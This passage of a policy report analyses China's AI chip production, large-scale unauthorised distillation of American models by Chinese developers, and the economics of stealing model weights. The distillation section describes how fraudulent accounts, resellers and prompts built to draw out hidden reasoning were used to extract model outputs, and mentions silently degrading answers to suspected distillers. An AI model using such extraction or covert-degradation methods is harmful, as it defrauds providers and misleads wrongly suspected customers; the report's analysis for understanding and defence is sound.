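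Rated performance probably overstates how well Huawei's chips work in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei partly makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in its newest system. Chips at opposite ends of such a system communicate over shared network links that can become congested, so the system works best on tasks where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours.

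Huawei's output is still substantial for China. The 880,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei is expected to produce in 2026 would nearly double the roughly one million that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Whether Huawei can keep increasing output depends on lithography, yield and memory.

### Lithography machines

Lithography machines can print finer circuits with light of a shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML sells them, for around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

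Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes Huawei's processors, therefore uses older lithography machines that work with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. SMIC prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more opportunities for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030.

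China is trying to build an EUV machine. Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a Reuters investigation, describes a prototype that a team of former ASML engineers completed in Shenzhen in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip by that December. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Reuters relied mainly on two unnamed people for its account of the machine.

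Those two people said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Some of the recruits worked under false names, and a wider Chinese campaign to attract chip experts from abroad offered signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). This does not establish that anyone stole trade secrets. Former ASML employees may work where they like if they keep the company's secrets, and Reuters could not determine whether anyone had taken legal action against those on the project.

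In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing trade secrets. The defendant filed for bankruptcy but, according to court documents, continued to operate in Beijing with Chinese government support. The main beneficiary of the alleged theft therefore seems to have been the defendant's own business.

The former ASML engineers could bring their knowledge of EUV machines to Shenzhen, but not the parts. The machines focus light with mirrors that take the German company Zeiss months to make, and the Chinese prototype lags mainly because researchers have struggled to obtain comparable optics. The team salvages other components from older ASML machines or buys them second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries. These sources may be enough for a prototype, but a production line would need a regular supply. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype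 in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China could be faster because it has a finished machine to copy, but even in half that time, it would not produce commercial chips until about 2034.

The Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source of just over 15 watts in autumn 2026. It needs three to five more years to turn this into a commercial product, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The light sources in early machines of ASML's NXE:3400 series produced 125 to 150 watts, which was far too little for mass production. The real difference in power is probably larger, because Langdao seems to measure the light before any mirror has collected it.

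China has made more progress with DUV. It has begun producing its own immersion machines, which are advanced DUV machines that sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes a move towards limited commercial deployment. These machines would not help SMIC print finer circuits than it can with ASML's, but they could let it build more production lines even if the United States and the Netherlands blocked further sales of DUV machines. Killian (2026), in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, suggests that they could be the start of a second semiconductor supply chain.

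### The yield of working dies

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Since defects occur more or less at random, a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. A simple model is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same density of defects, an AI die of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of only 12%.

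Huawei appears to have designed its newest chips around this problem. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and many of these dies came from TSMC through a front company. The Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, and its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, though SMIC's actual yields are not public. However, smaller dies have less room for the circuits that do the computing.

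A stolen recipe lists the manufacturing steps, their order and the machine settings. But the right settings depend on the machines, so engineers still have to run wafers through their own factory, find where defects arise and make adjustments. A chipmaker can shorten this work by hiring someone who has done it before. SMIC's engineers may also learn more slowly because they wait longer for results. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to go from starting wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months on similar TSMC processes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* (2026).

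A prominent recent theft of such process secrets was meant to benefit a Japanese company. Chen Li-ming left a yield engineering unit at TSMC to work in marketing for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, which sells chipmaking equipment. Prosecutors said that between 2023 and 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information, including secrets about the etching equipment in TSMC's new 2-nanometre process. According to Focus Taiwan (2026), he wanted to help Tokyo Electron sell more equipment to TSMC.

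In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison on charges that included violations of the National Security Act. It also gave Tokyo Electron a suspended fine of NT$150 million ($4.8 million), Taipei Times (2026) reported. The ruling was open to appeal. The case shows that insiders can copy even TSMC's most valuable secrets, but it is not evidence of Chinese espionage. SMIC could not have used the secrets to reproduce the process, because TSMC makes 2-nanometre chips with EUV machines, which SMIC lacks.

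### High-bandwidth memory

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Huawei's AI chip production more than anything else. HBM is made of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, so a company has to master DRAM first. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, did this partly with technology from Samsung.

In September 2016 a Samsung engineer named Park allegedly copied the specifications of the company's 18-nanometre DRAM process by hand onto 12 pages and smuggled them out. The recipe had 620 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. Jeon, a former Samsung employee who had joined the Chinese chipmaker CXMT, testified that its chief executive demanded Samsung's recipes and equipment information from Korean staff. The chief executive allegedly threatened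 to report them to the Korean government if they refused.

Jeon received about 2.9 billion won (roughly $2 million) from CXMT over six years. In autumn 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld Jeon's conviction for leaking and using Samsung's technology but reduced the prison sentence from seven years to five, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. Another former Samsung employee, Kim, who had led the first phase of development at CXMT, received a prison sentence of six years and four months at a retrial in April. Interpol has issued a notice for Park.

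A second set of cases concerns the next phase of CXMT's development project. In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul indicted ten people, including former Samsung employees and members of CXMT's development team. According to SamMobile (2025), the alleged leak enabled CXMT to make 10-nanometre-class DRAM, which includes 18-nanometre chips, from 2023 and cost Samsung around 5 trillion won. Trials of former Samsung staff who moved to CXMT were still under way in autumn 2026.

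CXMT benefited in both sets of cases. Pakistan Today's *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) reported that Korean authorities believe the 18-nanometre leak also helped China towards HBM. But at the start of 2026, more than nine years after Park allegedly copied the recipe, CXMT still made too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips. A DRAM recipe does not cover how to thin the finished dies, run vertical connections through them and bond them into a stack without damaging any. American export controls also cover some of the machines that make those connections.

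Huawei has filled the gap mostly with foreign HBM and slower memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before American restrictions took effect, and smugglers have since brought in more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production in 2026 divides as follows:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
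| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Chinese HBM production is growing quickly from a low base. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei depended entirely on Chinese HBM, it would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. That is only slightly more than Huawei's total of 880,000 for this year. But chips with Chinese HBM account for only about 120,000 of that total, so their output would have grown about eightfold.

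Nvidia's faster chips also offset much of China's progress in memory. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers. It also gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, which makes the total gap in computing power nearly 200 to one. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would still leave a total gap of about 100 to one.

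The 1% projection somewhat understates what China could make without foreign memory, because it leaves out chips that do not use HBM, such as the 950PR. Another 750,000 of these chips would add about 380,000 H100-equivalents and raise Huawei's share to 1.4%. They are best suited to the first stage of inference, when the model processes the user's prompt, because slow memory matters less there. Smuggled HBM could add more, but even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much as domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, a trade worth over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

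### Forecasts of faster growth

Chinese accounts emphasise how fast the whole industry is growing. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst, argues in Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) that the gap with the international frontier is "no longer wide". Huawei says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report, notes that nobody has independently verified this.

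Most of these claims are compatible with Epoch AI's estimates. Huawei can outsell Nvidia in China while producing far less computing power overall, because export controls limit what Nvidia can sell there and Beijing discourages purchases of Nvidia chips. SMIC's results include many simpler chips, and the AI-related products it singled out were power, controller and specialty memory chips rather than AI processors. In a later Global Times article (2026), Xiang himself named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck and said the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last for quite some time.

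Huawei's most ambitious answer to the lithography problem is to stack two layers of processor circuits, which it calls LogicFolding. Huawei says its first phone chip with this design, the Kirin 9050, is in mass production and has 53.5% more transistors in the same area, according to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). China can still import most of the machines that bond the layers together. But AI dies are larger and hotter than phone chips, and both dies in a stack have to work. If only 12% of dies were good, only about 1% of randomly paired stacks would be. Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced dies.

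Some foreign analysts expect China to become self-sufficient much sooner. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that the supply of Chinese AI chips could exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to Wccftech's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand*. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast of Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. He predicts a severe shortage of chipmaking capacity in 2027 that will last until the middle or second half of 2028, and thinks processors may remain scarce after that. The Institute for Progress expects about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027 to come from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews.

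The disagreement over memory is more serious. *Escape Velocity* (2026), by the technology consultancy Futurum, forecasts that China will be self-sufficient in memory by 2027 or 2028. It puts CXMT one generation behind in HBM and says the company ships the equivalent of HBM3E, which SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind. Futurum also cites the rise in CXMT's quarterly revenue from $160 million in early 2023 to $3.3 billion in late 2025, but this is weak evidence about HBM, which takes up less than a tenth of CXMT's DRAM capacity even in 2026.

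China's AI chip production could grow much faster after 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese factories process two million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. The calculation is rough and assumes that Huawei's chips keep doubling in speed with each generation. If it is roughly right, the controls on memory and chipmaking tools are delaying a large Chinese AI chip industry by several years but will not prevent one.

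An early test will be the Ascend 960DT, a training chip. Huawei plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That is three quarters ahead of schedule, but Huawei admits it cannot meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). The number of chips delivered will therefore be more informative than the launch date. If Huawei ships several hundred thousand and analysts who take them apart find Chinese HBM comparable to HBM3E, Futurum's forecast will look much stronger. If they find Samsung or SK Hynix memory, which analysts found in the 910C, it would mean that Huawei still depends on foreign supplies.

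CXMT's output will be the best evidence about China's AI chip production in 2028. Epoch AI's projection assumes that CXMT will make 55,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2027, so if it makes many more with good yields, the projection is too low. In lithography, the main sign of progress would be SMIC using Chinese immersion machines to make AI processors in volume. If the Shenzhen prototype produces working chips by 2028, China will have met the government's target, but it will still have to build more of these machines and make them reliable enough for a factory.

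## Copying American models through their answers

A developer that is short of chips can save computing power by training its model on the answers of a better one. AI developers call this distillation. It requires only the kind of access that paying customers have, not stolen files. American companies and the US government accuse six Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale without permission. The evidence that this happens is strong, although much of it is unpublished. The number of months it saves China is much less certain.

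### Training on another model's answers

The developer first collects many prompts, such as math problems or requests to fix software. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers. After throwing out the bad answers, it trains its own model, the student, on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens the teacher actually wrote. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

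loss(θ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log p_θ(yᵢₜ | xᵢ, earlier tokens of yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the teacher's answer to it, yᵢₜ is token number t of that answer, and p_θ is the probability that the student gives this token after reading the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

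A company that distils its own model can use both the text the model wrote and the probabilities it gave to the tokens it did not choose. An outsider usually sees only the text and therefore needs more of it.

Distillation costs much less than reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use to teach their models most new skills. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a hard problem many times and learns from the score of each attempt. An attempt can run to thousands of tokens and yield a single score, and many attempts fail. A student model that imitates a teacher's successful answer gets a correction at every token, and another company has already paid for the computing used on failed attempts. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment with a small DeepSeek model, whose score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to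 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. The result shows how much a weak model can learn from a strong one, but a model already close to the frontier has less to gain.

Developers can also use a teacher to invent practice tasks, remove errors from training data and grade the student's work, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grading matters most for long tasks. Almost any model can check a sum, but only a very capable one can check whether a program still works after translation into another programming language. A student that learns from grades can also find solutions the teacher would not have written, so the teacher's own level limits it less.

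### When distillation is unauthorised

Much distillation is legitimate. Companies use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers train custom versions of its models. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese developer that uses a false account to distil Claude breaks the rules on access as well as use.

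The law is less clear than the contracts. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or unauthorised computer access under American law, but those offences concern how a developer gets the answers, not whether it may train on them. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Anthropic wants Congress to declare industrial-scale distillation illegal, which suggests that existing law does not clearly prohibit it. A bill against it, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April 2026.

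The American companies can also be accused of hypocrisy, since authors, artists and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. This may weaken their moral case, but it is irrelevant to whether Chinese companies used false accounts.

### The accusations and the denials

Suspicion of DeepSeek goes back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, as Just Security recounts. The first detailed figures came on 23 February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

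| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Programming, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

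The companies accessed Claude through resellers, which spread requests over many accounts and cloud platforms and mixed them with ordinary customers' traffic. Each American provider therefore saw only part of a campaign, and the resellers soon replaced any account it closed.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 learned to imitate good solutions from only about 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that each company's share would exceed R1's dataset by orders of magnitude, but this assumes that the companies had equal shares of the exchanges. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of them, so if its exchanges were of average length, it collected roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset. The February figures are strong evidence of large-scale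 copying by MiniMax, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek depended on Claude.

Google and OpenAI have reported similar attempts. Google described one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its model's reasoning, but did not say who was behind it. OpenAI reported that Chinese distillers changed their methods in response to its defences, and it later linked part of an attempt to extract protected reasoning to people associated with Moonshot.

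In a White House memorandum on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, and promised to share intelligence with American companies. He also argued that developers who rely on distillation build on "fragile foundations", as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By late July he was alleging that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model, and Forkast linked the charge to Kimi K3, which Moonshot had just released.

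On 8 September the NSA (America's electronic intelligence agency), the FBI and CISA (the government's cybersecurity agency) issued a joint advisory with the most specific accusations so far. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematic extraction from American models since late 2024. The agencies allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They say Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also point out that DeepSeek's celebrated $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of the data it obtained through distillation.

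The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them. They also called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, but the volume of copied answers cannot establish that, because it does not show how much worse the models would have been without the copying.

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Moonshot has told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture and has denied that the gains came from distillation. Even if distillation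 did not produce the gains, Moonshot could still have collected answers from American models.

Outsiders cannot check the account data behind the accusations, and the American developers making them have an interest in keeping competitors away from their models. But some of the evidence comes from China. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reports that Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 describe how to distil leading models, including without authorisation. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has called on Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his own AI division from distilling other companies' models, which suggests that some in the industry were doing it.

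### How many months it saves

The most widely cited estimate comes from the Institute for Progress. As Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, summarises it, an American advantage of about 16 to one in training compute should put Chinese models about 13 months behind. They are in fact about six and a half months behind, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. In terms of compute:

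16 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or four doublings

13 months ÷ 4 = 3.25 months per doubling

6.5 months ÷ 3.25 = 2 doublings, or a fourfold advantage

Chinese models therefore perform as if the American compute advantage were only four to one. On this estimate, distillation helps China as much as quadrupling its training compute would, while smuggled and rented chips roughly double the compute it can use.

The calculation assumes a log-linear relationship, in which each doubling of the compute advantage adds the same number of months to the lead. This is reasonable as a first approximation, because each further step in capability requires a multiple of the previous compute. If the effective compute of both countries grows by a factor g each year, a country with R times less compute reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold. That takes

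lead in months = 12 × log R ÷ log g

The formula gives 13 months for a 16-fold advantage if g is about 13. But the result depends heavily on R and g, and both are uncertain.

Published estimates of R range from 16 down to about five, the ratio for all compute once China's smuggled and rented chips are counted. The table keeps 3.25 months per doubling and changes only the ratio:

| American compute advantage | Expected lead | Difference from the actual 6.5 months |
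|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 10 to 1 | 10.8 months | 4.3 months |
| 5 to 1 | 7.5 months | 1 month |

The lowest ratio leaves almost nothing for distillation to explain. The ratio for training could well be higher than the ratio for all compute, so the top row may still be right, but the estimate of distillation's effect depends heavily on which ratio is used.

The growth rate matters almost as much. The compute used to train the largest models grows four to five times a year, so a g of 13 implies that training efficiency only about triples each year. Yet a separate report from the institute (IFP) on managing automated AI research suggests that efficiency may be growing at least tenfold a year. In that case, g would be about 45, a 16-fold advantage would be worth less than nine months, and only about two months would remain to be explained.

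MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median of 16-fold a year for the fall in compute needed to match an existing model, and its author's forecast for the next year ranges from twofold to 200-fold. At the median, the expected lead would be just under eight months. However, these fast rates probably include some of the benefit of distillation, since copying is one way later developers match an old result with less compute. The two-month figure is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate.

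Even if correct, the difference between the expected and actual leads would reflect more than distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the same estimate but attributes the gain to everything a follower can learn from a leader. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. For example, a Chinese developer can buy the same training tasks more cheaply once they exist. Spying may also contribute. Good Chinese research, which isn't copying, would narrow the gap too.

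Other estimates are inconclusive. IFP's report starts from a tenfold compute advantage and an eight-month lead, and says that countering distillation could add about seven months, though it attributes the seven-month figure to an American industry estimate. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Anthropic has argued that action against both distillation and evasion of the chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but this estimate doesn't separate the effects of the two policies, and Anthropic supports both.

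A direct test of how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers. CNAS notes that no outside analyst has the base model, the company's own data or the distilled data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Without such a test, it is reasonable to believe that distillation saves Chinese developers some months. A saving equal to half of the US lead is possible, but nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

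### What a copied model lacks

A student model learns only from the teacher's answers that its developer has collected. It can do nearly as well as the teacher on the kinds of problems those answers cover, but on other kinds it may have learned the form of a good answer without the skill needed to solve the problem. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees some brittleness of this kind in Kimi K3 despite its very strong benchmark scores.

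The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, assessed Kimi K3 on cyberattacks, a skill that is hard to copy. In the exploit test, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and has to turn it into a working attack. The institutes gave credit for intermediate steps, and Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It got partway through many tasks but completed none. In the simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

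The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 comes closer to its American rivals in ordinary programming than in computer security. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. A developer that asks a public version for a working exploit is likely to get a refusal, which teaches the model being trained nothing about exploits.

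But the result does not prove that Moonshot distilled anything. The company may have spent its limited compute on skills that customers pay for, and CNAS warns that this would produce the same pattern of scores as distillation. The institutes also called their results preliminary. Their overall estimate for Kimi K3 is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

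The copier also needs a good model to begin with. Pretraining on trillions of tokens gives the student the general knowledge it needs to learn from the teacher's answers. According to IFP, a student gains less from distillation the smaller it is compared with its teacher, so a developer without the chips to train a large model cannot compensate by collecting more answers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), and the White House asserts that Moonshot trained it on Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand. If so, Moonshot's best model depended on rented American chips, whether or not it also learned from American models' answers. Someone familiar with the company's operations said that without any overseas compute, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

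Copying also makes it hard to take the lead. According to AI Under Heaven's account of a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang told ByteDance's researchers that distilling Claude would let them keep closing the gap but make it hard to surpass the original. The Information gave another reason for the ban, to avoid angering the White House. Zhang's argument is sound for a developer that only imitates. A developer that distils first and then continues with its own reinforcement learning could in principle overtake the original, but the reinforcement learning needs compute that Chinese companies lack.

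### The countermeasures of 2026

American developers have tried to make copying harder to hide, more expensive and less useful. In February Anthropic described software that looks for coordinated accounts and for prompts designed to draw out a model's reasoning. It also tightened identity checks for the kinds of accounts that distillers abused most often. American developers already hid their models' full reasoning from users, but in August they discovered a weakness that exposed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken steps to fix the weakness. Anthropic now also charges for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation.

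These newer measures followed a steep rise in reported distillation. In September Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, about eleven times the total it had disclosed in February. It says its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of its revenue. A company would be unlikely to accept such a loss just for appearances. But Anthropic can measure only the distillation it detects, and it admits that the measures may not work for long.

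A 90% cut would also leave ten times as many messages as a 99% cut. Out of 36 million messages a month, 3.6 million would remain, more than Anthropic's February figure for Moonshot's entire campaign, rather than 360,000. Distillers who lose access will presumably drop their least valuable prompts first, so the loss in capability should be smaller than the loss in data.

The September advisory recommended that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. This could spoil a distiller's dataset in ways that are hard to notice, but customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers without being able to tell. Sharing information between companies carries less risk, and CNAS and IFP both want the government to make clear that such sharing would not breach antitrust law. Export controls offer little direct help. When CNAS published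 its study in June, the Commerce Department did not treat network access to a model as a controlled item, so blacklisting a reseller would not necessarily have stopped an American company from answering its requests.

It is too early to see how the measures against distillation affect Chinese models. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, is late, but Reuters' sources attribute the delay to the new limits on rented compute. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling because American models now hide more of their reasoning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the measures against distillation to affect intermediate releases first, because these depend mostly on post-training. He expects the compute limits to affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

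The two policies came within weeks of each other, so their effects will be hard to separate, though differences between companies may help. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres, while DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei to use its chips. If DeepSeek's next models fall back about as far as Moonshot's, the more likely cause is losing access to American models' answers. If Moonshot's fall back much further, losing rented chips probably matters more.

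Blocking access does not remove what Chinese developers have already learned. Most of their leading models are open-weight, so a developer that never had access to Claude can still train on the answers of a Chinese model that was trained on Claude's.

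## Theft of model weights and research secrets

A developer that distils an American model gets an imitation, while one that steals the weights gets the model itself. Stealing the research behind the model could help a developer build its own model more cheaply. Chinese hackers have targeted American AI companies, and a Google engineer took thousands of pages of secrets while setting up a company in China. But no company or government has publicly confirmed that China has stolen the weights of a leading American model.

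### What stolen weights save

A model's weights are stored as very large files. American developers keep the size of their best models secret, but a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, like Moonshot's Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes if each parameter occupies one byte. A thief with a gigabit connection could copy a model that size in just over six hours.

Training such a model takes months. Suppose the training run needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak:

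5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds

1.25 × 10¹² ÷ 86,400 ≈ 14.5 million chip-days

14.5 million ÷ 100,000 chips ≈ 145 days

Stolen weights would save a developer with only 20,000 chips the two years it would need for the same training run. They would save less time for China as a whole, because a developer that controlled all of the roughly 4.6 million H100-equivalents available to China could finish the run in about three days.

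The final run uses only part of the computing power behind a model, however. Experiments use most of the computing power at many frontier developers, as Mahmood (2026) notes in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his testimony to a House committee for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. If the final run accounted for a tenth of the computing power behind the model, the thief would save about 145 million chip-days.

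The thief still needs chips to run the model. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses, and many models use only some of their parameters at a time. Suppose the stolen model uses 200 billion. Suppose also that each chip sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, less than in training because it spends more time waiting for data from memory. A service that produces ten trillion tokens a day would then need:

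2 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 4 × 10²⁴ operations a day

4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 460,000 chips

That is more than four times as many chips as the training run used, and the thief would need them for as long as the service ran. A smaller operation could still be dangerous. Under the same assumptions, 1,000 chips would produce about 22 billion tokens a day, which is plenty for a team of hackers but far too little for a commercial rival to ChatGPT.

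Training a successor would take even more chips. Training compute usually grows four to five times a year, so a model one year newer would need at least 2 × 10²⁷ operations, or about 580 days on the same 100,000 chips. The thief could reduce the compute needed by training the stolen model further or by training a new model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Stolen weights are better for distillation than a paid account because the thief can see the probability of every possible token and nobody can cut off access.

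Stolen weights also lose their value quickly. Chinese developers usually match a new American model within four to eight months, so stealing one on the day of its release would put them ahead of their own schedule by about that much. By the end of that time, American developers would probably have better models. A thief who wanted to stay level with them would have to keep stealing, or steal models before their release.

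### Methods, code and hardware designs

Stolen training methods and code raise the efficiency term in effective compute. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. If a thief obtains methods that it would otherwise have found m months later, its effective compute therefore grows by a factor of

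2^(m ÷ 8)

Stealing six months' worth of research methods would multiply a country's effective compute by about 1.7, and stealing a year's worth would multiply it by 2.8. For a country with 4.6 million H100-equivalents, a factor of 1.7 would be equivalent to about three million more chips. It would have the same effect as reducing an American compute lead from 5:1 to 3:1.

This is a rough guide. Efficiency may have improved faster since 2023, which would make recent methods more valuable. But Chinese researchers discover many methods themselves, and a thief gains nothing from stealing a method it already knows. Some methods may help only on clusters larger than the thief can build.

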